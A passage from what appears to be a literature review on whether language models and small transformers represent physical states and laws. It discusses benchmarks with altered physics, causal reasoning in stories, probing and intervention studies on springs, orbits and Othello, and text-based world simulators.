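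In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. They scored each model on both how closely it predicted objects' paths and how well it explained the law behind them. The strongest models passed only about half of the worlds, and consistently failed where the explanation involved something they couldn't observe directly, such as a hidden kind of particle or an extra dimension. Open models did considerably worse, and they did about as well with randomly chosen experiments as with experiments they chose themselves.

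In that study, the model that predicted most accurately did not give the best explanations. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to fit the data without revising its picture of the world. A model can evidently predict motion in an unfamiliar world without being able to state the law that governs it, as Gemini may have done under *F* = *mv*.

Failures in these tests are hard to attribute to a textual prior, because a model may have chosen poor experiments, as in PhysMent, and a world with a hidden dimension would be difficult for anyone. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) could help because its base set includes a scene with ordinary physics, containing three movable balls and a grey tile that does nothing, alongside 14 scenes that each change a single law. If a model explores the ordinary scene well but misses a changed law in another, poor exploration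 is a less likely explanation.

### Pictures of unusual events

An image can also contradict what usually happens. *InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) presents generated videos of collisions between simple objects, some with altered laws of motion. Normally, if a moving ball hits a stationary, equally heavy ball head-on and no energy is lost, the first ball stops and the second moves off. In one altered version, the first ball carries on at the same speed. In another, only red objects pass through other objects.

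The researchers showed more than a dozen models a few example videos that obeyed an altered law, then showed them the first frame of a new video and asked what would happen in the collision. Examples improved the models' predictions only when the examples agreed with ordinary physics. Open and proprietary models both had trouble with the altered laws, and many seemed to rely on the examples' text and ignore the videos.

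The models also struggled with the ordinary collisions, so their low scores on the altered ones are weaker evidence of a textual prior overriding the picture than they seem. A model that can't predict a normal collision from a picture will probably fail on an altered one for the same reason. The difference in how much the examples helped is more informative than those scores.

*Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between open and proprietary models on a simpler task. Its benchmark, CAIT, has 400 generated images of reversed roles, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger or a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. The model has to choose between a description of the picture and a description of the usual event.

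| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People | 95% |
| Proprietary models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4) | 81% to 89% |
| Open models that reason before they answer | 55% to 68% |
| Open models that answer directly | 33% to 48% |

Ling and colleagues say that the open models that answer directly performed at chance. But the lowest scores were below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that those models preferred the usual event to the one in the picture. When open models described the pictures in their own words, they often replaced the strange event with the usual one.

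Asking models to reason before answering helped, with one Qwen3 model's score rising from 38% to 64%. But it also led to a new kind of error, in which some models generated arguments that the picture couldn't show what it seemed to show because such a thing was impossible.

The open models in the table are small, with at most 16 billion weights, so the gap may reflect size more than openness. The test also involves almost no physics, because no physical law prevents a rabbit from chasing a tiger and the model doesn't have to predict anything. CAIT adds evidence that a strong prior can make a model misread the state of a scene.

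### Stories with surprising causes

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would accept causal links that a story states but readers wouldn't expect. They started with a chain of events in which each causes the next, had a language model turn the chain into a story, and asked whether one event in the story causes another. Researchers who saw only the stories could reconstruct the chain in 98 of 100 cases.

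The first experiment varied the order in which a story mentions events. In one story, a charity fundraiser was possible because of a successful wine tasting, which someone had organised because an art exhibition drew a sophisticated crowd. The exhibition happened first, but the story mentions it last. GPT-4o did well when stories mentioned causes before effects. It did worse when they mentioned effects first, and worse still as the chain of events got longer. It often treated whichever event the story mentioned first as the cause.

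The next experiment varied whether the story agreed with what the model would otherwise predict. In one story, a woman's stressful job leads to a lack of sleep, which makes her unusually cheerful, and her good mood sharpens her thinking. A model asked whether the stressful job leads to happiness should answer yes, because it does in this story.

To test this on more realistic material, the researchers took chains of causes from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web. A language model wrote the sentences for some stories, and the rest used the original sentences from CauseNet. The researchers found conflicts by prompting the model to identify unusual causal links.

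| | Asked directly | Asked to reason first | Answer taken from the model's own list of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written story, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written story, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Original sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Original sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the researchers asked the model to write out the whole chain of causes, then read the answer off that chain themselves. Conflict hardly mattered with this procedure, so the model could evidently extract the causal links stated in the story, but it failed to use them when it answered a question directly. In the backwards stories, accuracy was about the same as it had been without the chain, even when the researchers gave the model its own chain along with the story.

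Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. In one of the conflicting chains, streambank erosion leads through several steps to higher prices. Someone could accept each step and still deny that erosion causes higher prices, because the influence is remote. The original sentences also don't always describe the same events. One story begins with accidents among tired workers in mines and factories, but "these accidents" then become the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. Reading the answer off a written chain avoids these doubts because it treats every earlier event as a cause of every later one. This probably explains part of the 41-point gap in the bottom row.

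The objection is weaker for stories like the one about the cheerful insomniac, which is coherent and explicit. Yamin and colleagues' results are good evidence that prior belief often overrode a stated cause in models from 2024.

Newer models vary widely in how well they handle counter-intuitive effects. He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, asked four models about 40 published findings on the effects of policies. Some findings were counter-intuitive. For example, when daycares fined parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. On the counter-intuitive findings with three possible answers, GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 73.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 64.8% and GPT-4.1 43.2%. Guessing would score 33%.

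Asking the models to think step by step raised accuracy by 27 points on findings that most people would expect, but by only 14 on the counter-intuitive ones. He suggests that the reasoning starts from the intuitive answer and only partly corrects it. The evidence is thin, because only eight of the counter-intuitive findings had three possible answers. The models also did no worse overall on these eight than on the obvious findings, getting 69% right compared with 68%.

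He's prompts don't state the finding, so the test measures a model's prior or its ability to infer the finding, not whether it accepts a premise. But one version of the prompt included a false premise, an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, and accuracy on the eight findings dropped from 70% to 42%. A model whose answers follow its prior rather than a story about a stressful job may therefore still follow a prompt that cites experts. A test with only one kind of premise could give the wrong impression of whether the prior or the premise usually determines the answer.

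### Long answers to what-if questions

The tests so far have short answers. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 open questions that models answer in free text. No question has a single right answer. The questions are about imaginary changes to the world, and many come from websites where people discuss such things for fun. About half are scientific or technical, and most of the others are about history and society. Around a quarter of the total concern physical and planetary systems.

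A language model, GPT-5.4, breaks each answer into claims and identifies the causal links between them. It then gives the answer two scores. The process score is the share of causal links that the text clearly supports:

process score = supported causal links ÷ all causal links

The rubric score measures how well the answer meets criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms and respecting scientific constraints. The final score is the average of the two scores.

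GPT-5.5 did best with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.33. The other three models scored between 52 and 55.

The process score measures whether an answer states a link clearly, not whether the link is true. Suppose a model predicts that if the Moon vanished, the tides would grow stronger and flood coastal cities. The tides would in fact become much weaker, because the Moon causes most of them. But the answer states both links plainly, so both would count as supported. The mistake may lower the rubric score, but it wouldn't lower the process score. A correct link that the answer leaves for the reader to infer would count as unsupported.

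GPT-5.5 belongs to the same model family as the judge, GPT-5.4, which might have inflated its score. To check, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rescore all the answers. The ranking stayed the same, and GPT-5.5's score rose slightly to 65.06. This mostly addresses the concern about family bias, though both judges are language models and may give higher scores to the same style of explanation. GPT-5.4's final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's scores, compared with 0.94 between different people.

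Wang and colleagues also examined the errors in answers that scored below 60. In five of the models, 30% to 39% of these answers strayed from the premise, but only 14.5% did in GPT-5.5. In every model, more of them (49% to 70%) had gaps in the chain of causes, so by this measure the models skipped steps more often than they reverted to what usually happens.

Questions with numerical answers can be graded without a rubric or subjective judgement. For example, if a prompt says that gravity is twice as strong, a mug that falls off a kitchen table hits the floor at 5.4 metres per second instead of 3.8, so a model that answers 3.8 has ignored the premise.

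## Physical quantities and laws inside trained networks

A model that answers 5.4 metres per second has evidently used the doubled gravity, but its answer doesn't show what went on inside the network. Researchers with access to the activations can search them for the mug's height or speed. Such a finding may support the claim that the quantity can be read from the network, that the network uses it, or that the network extends it to new tasks.

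Suppose a small network predicts where a weight bouncing on a spring will be a tenth of a second from now. If a probe can recover the weight's speed from the activations, the speed is readable. If researchers alter the activations so that the probe reads twice the speed, and the network then predicts that the weight will move about twice as far, the network uses the speed. If they give the network a few examples of a new task, such as predicting how hard the weight would hit a hand in its path, and it then gets new cases right, it has extended what it learned about speed.

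To simulate events, the network must at least use the quantity, because a transition rule has to act on the state. Predicting unfamiliar scenes also depends on whether the network extends the quantity to them.

### A method from a board game

Much of the method comes from work on Othello, a game in which each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between two of the player's own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves, such as "A4". The training data included neither the board nor the rules, and Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, but the model learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could use probes to read which discs were on which squares from the model's activations. When they altered the activations so that the probes indicated a different board, the predicted moves changed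 to match that board.

A probe can miss a quantity if it is trained to detect the quantity in the wrong form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), linear probes of a model trained on Othello games worked much better when each disc was labeled "mine" or "theirs" from the current player's perspective instead of "black" or "white".

*In-context learning enables continental-scale subsurface temperature prediction from sparse local observations* (2026) applies the method to physics, using a network that predicts underground temperatures. The researchers train a probe for a quantity such as uranium concentration, then shift the activation along the probe's direction. They check whether the predicted temperature rises, as it should, because decaying uranium heats the surrounding rock. This is a stricter test than checking whether the prediction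 changes at all.

### Three masses on springs

Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, looked for physical quantities in a model trained on text. They simulated three masses in a row, joined by two springs, and wrote the positions at each step as three-digit numbers. The prompt to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, specified what kind of system the numbers came from but included no masses, spring strengths or equations. The model then predicted the third mass's position for 32 more steps, given the true positions of the other two at each step.

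The researchers measured errors in position and in the change from one step to the next, because a flat line through the middle of the motion can have a moderate position error while missing the motion entirely. Both errors fell as the history in the prompt grew from 32 to 512 steps. With a short history, the predictions often had only the rough shape of the oscillation, but with a long one they followed its timing and size more closely. This improvement alone is weak evidence of simulation, because a longer record of a repeating motion contains more stretches similar to the current one that a network could copy.

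The researchers also recorded the activation just before each predicted number. They calculated how strongly each of its 5,120 components correlated with the system's kinetic energy (the energy of motion), its potential energy (here, energy stored in the springs), their sum and their difference. The correlations with kinetic energy, potential energy and the difference were strongest in the middle layers. They were also higher in 20 runs that the model predicted well than in 20 where its predictions collapsed to a nearly flat line. The correlations with energy generally grew with the length of the history.

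The result for total energy is the least convincing. Without friction, total energy stays constant throughout a run, so 20 runs provide only 20 different values. If the activations also stayed fairly steady within each run, about 30 of the 5,120 components would have a correlation of 0.59 or more with any 20 values by chance. Song and colleagues report the 30 highest correlations in each layer. They found much lower correlations with random numbers of a similar size, but that comparison is fair only if each random number also stayed the same throughout a run. Chance is a less likely explanation for the correlations with kinetic and potential energy, because these change from step to step.

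### Energy or the size of the swing

The activations might be tracking the amplitude of the motion, meaning how far the masses swing, instead of their energy. For a single weight on a spring of stiffness *k*, swinging a distance *A* to either side,

energy = ½ × *k* × *A*²

On a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a 10-centimetre swing has 0.5 joules of energy and a 20-centimetre swing has 2 joules. Activity in a network that represented only amplitude would therefore correlate with energy. Comparing springs of different stiffness could separate amplitude from energy, since a 10-centimetre swing on a spring four times as stiff also has 2 joules.

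The positions in the prompt can't fully determine the energy. Doubling every mass and the stiffness of every spring would double the energy but leave every position the same. Song and colleagues varied the masses and springs between runs without stating them in the prompt, so no network could have calculated the energy itself. A network's activity could correlate with energy only through a property of the motion, such as amplitude or speed.

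The energy correlations probably don't come from just copying the latest number. The third mass's position correlated more strongly with the activations in failed runs than in successful ones, while kinetic and potential energy showed the opposite pattern. But the researchers didn't include amplitude in the comparison.

To find out whether the energy-related components affect the predictions, they used gradient attribution:

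attribution = component's value × change in log *p*(predicted digits) per unit change in the component

In the middle layers, components that correlated more strongly with energy also tended to have larger attributions, but only in successful runs. Position showed little such relationship. This is some evidence that the model uses these components, but it is weaker than the evidence an intervention would give. The formula estimates the effect of a large change from the effect of a tiny one, and a network may respond differently to a large change. The comparison also used only the sizes of the attributions, so it can't show whether the prediction would change as it would with more energy.

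Researchers could intervene by copying activations from a run with wide swings into one with narrow swings, then checking whether the predicted swing widens. Song and colleagues considered steering the model along a physical quantity, but thought it unclear how to do this for a quantity that varies continuously.

### Readable but unused

In *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026), a small network predicts the next state of a pendulum from its current state. A probe could read the pendulum's energy from the network's activations, accounting for almost all of its variation (*R*² = 1.00). The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that the probe used with the same part from a moment when the pendulum had a different energy. The prediction hardly changed, and the small changes had almost no correlation with the change in energy (−0.01).

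The network could predict the pendulum's motion without using the energy, because the angle and speed already determine what the pendulum does next. The researchers also trained a new output to predict the highest point of the swing from the same activations, and this time the correlation was 0.97. This was expected, because the highest point depends on the energy, but it confirms that the test can detect when the energy is used. The energy-related activity in Qwen3-14B could likewise be a by-product, although its attributions are some evidence against this.

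An intervention can also miss a quantity that the network uses. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) trained a series of probes on the same activations, each limited to information that the earlier ones hadn't used. It took tens of probes to exhaust the information about an object's speed or direction. If a network stores a quantity in that many ways, overwriting one copy may have little effect. Liao and Cao accept that their method can underestimate how much a network uses a quantity for this reason.

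### A transition rule in a small network

The best evidence that a network can learn a physical transition rule comes from a much simpler system. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the motion of a weight on a frictionless spring. The networks received a series of positions and velocities as numbers, with no text. If the weight has position *x* and velocity *v*, its next position and velocity are

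next *x* = *x* cos(*ω*Δ*t*) + (*v*/*ω*) sin(*ω*Δ*t*)

next *v* = −*ωx* sin(*ω*Δ*t*) + *v* cos(*ω*Δ*t*)

Here *ω* measures how fast the weight oscillates and Δ*t* is the time between steps. For example, a weight that starts at rest 10 centimetres from the centre passes through the centre a quarter of a cycle later. The four multipliers of *x* and *v* are the same at every step of a series, so a network could compute them from the earlier steps and apply them to the latest position and velocity. This would be simulation, with *x* and *v* as the state and the multipliers as the transition rule.

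The researchers compared this method, called the matrix exponential, with two approximations. The linear multistep method combines several earlier steps, and the Taylor method approximates the multipliers with a series. Each method uses its own multipliers, so the researchers looked for all three sets in the activations.

| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
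| How well a probe could read the multipliers, at best (*R*²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between readability and the network's accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of an activation's variation that the multipliers explained | 42% | 53% | 78% |
| Networks that still beat guessing after the intervention | 44% | 44% | 72% |

For the intervention in the last row, the researchers replaced an activation with one rebuilt from the multipliers alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, and their predictions were far more accurate than with the other methods. When the researchers rebuilt activations using a different time step, the networks they tested predicted as if the measurements had been further apart or closer together in time. This is strong evidence that the networks used the multipliers.

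The multipliers for the other two methods were also fairly readable, but the networks probably didn't use them. Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, and the other multipliers were about as readable there as in the real networks.

The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction, where the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of an activation's variation. Even on a simpler task, inferring a hidden number from examples and multiplying by it, interventions fully succeeded in only 4 of 25 networks. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a quantity.

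### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the orbit-predicting network mentioned earlier, which did not seem to use the Newtonian state, could extend what it had learned. The network was a transformer with 109 million weights, which they trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. It received only positions, written as tokens, and predicted the next ones.

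The network's predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had stopped moving. A network that predicted the same typical orbit for every planet couldn't be this accurate, so this network's predictions must have depended on the details of each system.

The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. They first gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. For one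 sample of systems, the program found

force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁))

which doesn't include distance at all. For another sample, it found

force ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. With a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law all five times, so the task was feasible.

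These formulas shouldn't be taken as laws inside the network, because the program returns the best short formula it can find even if the predictions follow no law. The evidence against the network having learned Newton's law is that its predicted forces were poor and fitted no single formula. It seems to have learned ways of continuing an orbit that work very well for positions but don't carry over to forces.

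### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which produces the two scores described earlier. Unlike probes that read activations, it uses only a network's answers after further training. A network's inductive bias is the way it tends to generalize from examples to new cases. A few examples never settle how it should answer new cases, so its answers show what it treats as similar.

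One of their tests involves movement along a line. Suppose Tom starts on the leftmost of five paving stones, and each move takes him one stone to the right, one to the left, or nowhere. Both "right" and "right, right, left" take him to the second stone. The researchers give each stone an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. They train the network on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the stone where Tom ends up, then test whether it can label new lists. They repeat this with 100 sets of examples.

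A network that tracks Tom's position should always give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label. The score for *respecting state* reflects how often the labels match when two lists end on the same stone. The score for *distinguishing state* reflects how often they differ when the lists end on different stones. A perfect score is 1.

| Network and task | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
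|---|---|---|
| LSTM, five positions | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, five positions | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, Othello, without training on games | 0.71 | 0.84 |

An LSTM is an older type of network that updates a running memory at each step, so it may be well suited to tracking a position. Before the extra training, the networks in the first three rows almost always predicted legal moves, but their scores were well below 1.

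In the Othello test, the transformer trained on games scored no better than an untrained one. But when the researchers trained both to judge which colour had more discs, the one trained on games was right 96% of the time and the other 75%, which suggests that it had learned something about the board. The inductive bias probe is demanding because the network sees only 100 examples with arbitrary labels.

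The networks also tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. When one of them was trained to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still gave a board with the right legal moves. This makes sense, because training had rewarded only the prediction of moves. Training on text may have a similar effect. A ceramic mug breaks on tile whether it falls from 75 centimetres or 80, so a network can learn to predict "breaks" without distinguishing the two heights.

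For orbits, the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary quantities calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The results were almost the same when they trained a network on simpler two-body systems.

### Three general-purpose models

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but not that the missing numbers were forces.

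Someone who guesses that they are forces can solve the problem with simple arithmetic. In the example prompt, the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance from the sun is about 728, so the force times the squared distance is about 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the force should be 0.0212/657, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

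Most of the models' predictions for five solar systems were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law, so they either didn't recognise that it applied or failed to carry out hundreds of calculations. The test doesn't show which. It used only one kind of prompt, and the models are from 2025. Later models have recovered some hidden laws in tests such as DiscoverPhysics.

### Changes that narrow the gap

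*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Training starts with a random vector for each token, so the network has to learn which bins are next to each other. Even after training, a probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an *R*² of only about 0.86. With positions this imprecise, the network would struggle to calculate distances, and therefore gravity.

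The first change was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This let small errors grow as the network predicted from its own predictions, and the planet's predicted path sometimes ended in the sun. The second change, adding random noise to the positions during training, taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With both changes, it predicted orbits more accurately than a network using tokens, but it still didn't represent forces precisely.

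The third change was to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the acceleration that curves its path. A network given only two positions therefore needs something like the gravitational force to predict the next one. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done.

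| | Force (*R*²) | Shape of the ellipse (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Network that sees 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Network that sees 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context predicted better, probably because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to small errors. Training only for accurate prediction would therefore do little to favor a method based on forces. The ellipse method isn't a stereotyped narrative either, since it depends on the shape of the particular orbit, but it would fail if a passing star pulled the planet off course.

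Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that represents forces would cope better with such unfamiliar cases, but they call this speculation. They only probed the network, so they didn't show that it uses the forces. The task was also easier than the original because the sun's pull was equally strong in every system, which made the force depend only on the planet's position.

### From columns of numbers to scenes in words

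These experiments show that a network trained to predict can learn a usable transition rule, as with the spring, or predict very accurately without learning the general law, as with the orbits. Neither result shows how a large language model predicts what happens to a falling mug. Language models are trained on many explanations of gravity, whereas the orbit network's training data didn't include even the word. But stories almost never provide exact measurements at regular intervals, which the spring networks had.

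Some studies from 2026 examine the internal activations of language models as they process text about physical situations. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Binwen Liu (2026) used simple stories in which people move between rooms and pick up or put down objects. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and then walks to the garden, the football is now in the garden, although the last sentence doesn't mention the football. Liu recorded Qwen2.5-7B's activation at the end of every sentence and tried to decode each object's location from it.

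A simple probe for the objects' locations was right only 42% of the time. Liu then trained one decoder to read where each person was and another to read who was holding each object, and added a fixed rule:

object's location = holder's location, if someone is holding it; otherwise, its previous location

This raised the accuracy to 98%. But much of the state tracking took place outside the language model, because Liu supplied the rule and the decoders combined information from the whole story. When the decoders had to read each sentence separately, accuracy fell to 46%, even with the same rule. The model's activations evidently represent what happens in each sentence, but this experiment doesn't show that they contain an up-to-date record of where everything is.

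The low scores don't show that the record is missing, either. A language model can use attention to retrieve information from earlier sentences, so it doesn't have to store every object's location at each full stop. Liu also didn't intervene on the activations, so the study doesn't show what the model uses.

A probe can also succeed just because the answer is easy to work out from the input. *CueClash* (2026) asked vision-language models about the three-dimensional layout of scenes, including some where a visual cue pointed to the wrong answer. On a set of these misleading items, a probe of one small model's activations was right 66% of the time and the model itself 51%. But another predictor that didn't use the model's activations was right 65% of the time, so the probe's success is weak evidence that the model encoded the right layout and failed to use it.

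Two other studies did intervene. In *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026), one problem was to find the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second, and its text also gave the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, whether the area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the probability it assigned to that answer was almost three times as high at 10 square metres as at 80.

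The researchers built 155 such sets of four prompts, differing only in a detail that couldn't affect the answer. In half of the 140 sets used in the main test of Qwen2.5-7B, changing the detail reduced the probability of the right answer by about 40% or more. The effect was largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In a problem whose answer was a torque of 6.928 newton-metres, mentioning an unrelated torque of 6.9 made the right answer over 20,000 times less probable. A predictor that used only the quantities in the physical law would give the right answer the same probability every time.

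Mishra and colleagues then disabled four attention heads in one layer. In 20 sets with a large effect, this removed or reversed the effect, while random changes of the same size did almost nothing. The result fits Studdiford and Lupyan's evidence that some attention heads carry incidental details. This intervention on a model reading about physics explains how an irrelevant number interferes with the answer, but not how the model calculates the energy.

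Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing physical prediction in words. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning or physical reasoning. Each task consisted of minimal pairs. In one physical example, replacing a calm lake with ploughed earth changes whether the surface reflects or absorbs sunlight.

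For each task, the researchers estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most to the answer. They then ran the models on a different task, replacing those neurons' activity with what it had been on the other version of each minimal pair. When both tasks were physical, accuracy fell by 16.0% on average. When the neurons had been identified on a physical task and the models were doing another kind of task, it fell by 4.1%. Disabling neurons for physical reasoning led the models to wrong conclusions but left their sentences well formed.

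The models therefore seem to use some of the same neurons for different physical tasks, and these are largely separate from the neurons they use for grammar. Shared vocabulary could explain part of this, since physical tasks all mention objects and materials. But GPT-2, an old model, can also represent these words, yet it did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks and didn't show the same separation between kinds of reasoning. The researchers also found that similarity in meaning didn't fully explain the overlap.

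The shared neurons might encode facts about materials, such as that dark soil absorbs sunlight, or they might help apply a rule to a scene. To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could copy the neurons' activity from a prompt about a mug falling from 75 centimetres into one about a fall from three metres. If the neurons encode the height and the model applies the right rule to it, the predicted speed at the floor should halve, from about 7.7 to 3.8 metres per second.

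## Predicting by writing out the steps or running a simulator

Researchers use probes and interventions to look for the state of a scene inside a network. A model can also record the state in the text it generates. This helps because the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many changes it can work through before producing each token.

Suppose Rosa drops her keys into an empty laundry basket in the bedroom and throws some shirts on top. She carries the basket to the kitchen, tips it into the washing machine, takes the basket back and starts the machine. A model that has to say what has happened to the keys could write this trace:

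| What happens | State written afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rosa drops her keys into the basket | Basket in bedroom; keys in basket |
| She throws shirts on top | Basket in bedroom; keys and shirts in basket |
| She carries the basket to the kitchen | Basket in kitchen; keys and shirts in basket |
| She tips it into the machine | Basket in kitchen, empty; keys and shirts in machine |
| She takes the basket back | Basket in bedroom, empty; keys and shirts in machine |
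| She starts the machine | Basket in bedroom, empty; keys and shirts in machine, wet |

Each row follows from the row above it and one event, so this is simulation with the state written in words. Suppose the model leaves the keys out of the second row because that part of the story is about shirts. If it works only from the row above, only the shirts go into the machine. The last place it recorded the keys is the basket, so it answers that they are dry and in the bedroom. It applied the right rule at every later step, but the state it was working from was missing a fact. The story is still in the prompt, so the model could find the keys again, but it would then have to redo the later steps.

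*Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) reports a test of language models on three finite-state machines, each a set of states with rules for moving between them. One is a simplified Mario game, in which the character is small, super, fire or miss. The researchers gave the models the rules, a starting state and a random series of actions, and asked for the final state. Accuracy fell as the series got longer, especially when the models answered directly. Writing out the steps improved accuracy a lot, but took about 25 times as long as running the same rules as a program, which was always right.

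Those prompts stated every rule, but prompts about household scenes leave out rules such as that things in a basket move with it. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) compared detailed and minimal rules for moving around a grid. Models predicted the next position less accurately with the minimal rules, which left them to fill in the rest from prior knowledge. A model may therefore be able to follow a transition rule stated in the prompt but still supply the wrong one for a household scene.

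### Changes that nobody makes directly

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested single steps in 31 text games about scientific and everyday ideas. Each state lists about ten objects with properties such as temperature and location. In one example, a player turns on a sink with a cup in it. The action changes the sink from off to on. Water then fills the cup, although the player hasn't touched it. The researchers treated these as separate functions, where *c* is the game's rules and goal, *s*ₜ the current state and *a*ₜ the action:

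state after the action: *s*ₐ = *F*ₐ(*c*, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

state after the environment responds: *s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*ₑ(*c*, *s*ₐ)

score, and whether the game is over: *F*ᵣ(*c*, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

In Rosa's case, *F*ₐ switches the machine on and *F*ₑ wets the keys. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when it wrote out the whole next state. For the first two columns of figures, the prompt included human-written rules.

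| What GPT-4 had to predict | Something changes | Nothing changes | Something changes, no rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| Changes the environment makes | 38.6% | 73.8% | 24.4% |
| Both in one step | 59.9% | 63.5% | 54.1% |

GPT-4 predicted the environment's changes more accurately, at 49.7%, when it listed only what had changed and used rules that a language model had written. This was still far below its accuracy on direct effects.

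When GPT-4 predicted both kinds of change together, it often failed to update a property that it updated correctly when predicting only the environment's changes. This is like leaving Rosa's keys out of the trace. Reporting bias might contribute, since a writer who mentions turning on a tap seldom adds that the cup beneath it filled up. But many of GPT-4's other errors involved properties that require arithmetic, such as temperature, which suggests poor calculation more than a habit of following stories.

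Four of the researchers tried the task themselves on five games where GPT-4 had done especially poorly. They got 80% right and GPT-4 got 49%. Because they had also picked the cases so that GPT-4 would get about half right, the gap can't be used to estimate the difference across all the games.

A simulator that correctly predicts 59.9% of steps where something changes would get ten such steps in a row right only about 0.6% of the time, if its errors were independent. The 59.9% figure is for GPT-4, an old model, and is weak evidence about current ones.

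### Why the changed cases matter more

In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with only 1.5 billion weights on the same games. They first trained it to imitate responses from the larger DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it got the next state, the score and the game's status all correct. A second version used a reward tailored to the task.

| | Nothing changes | Something changes | Overall |
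|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 38.88% | 24.21% | 32.87% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.57% | 33.14% | 57.01% |
| With the tailored reward | 83.66% | 33.80% | 63.24% |
| GPT-4, listing differences only | 73.90% | 51.60% | 64.76% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 34.7 points on cases where nothing changed, but by 8.9 points on cases where something did. A program that always predicted no change would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. The overall scores imply that about 59% of the test cases are unchanged, so this program would score about 59% overall and beat the first reinforcement-learning model without using any information about the objects involved.

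The changed cases are better evidence that a model has learned a transition rule, because only they require it to work out a new state. The tailored reward added another ten points on the unchanged cases but less than one on the changed cases, so the extra training seems to have mostly improved the model's ability to predict that a state will stay the same.

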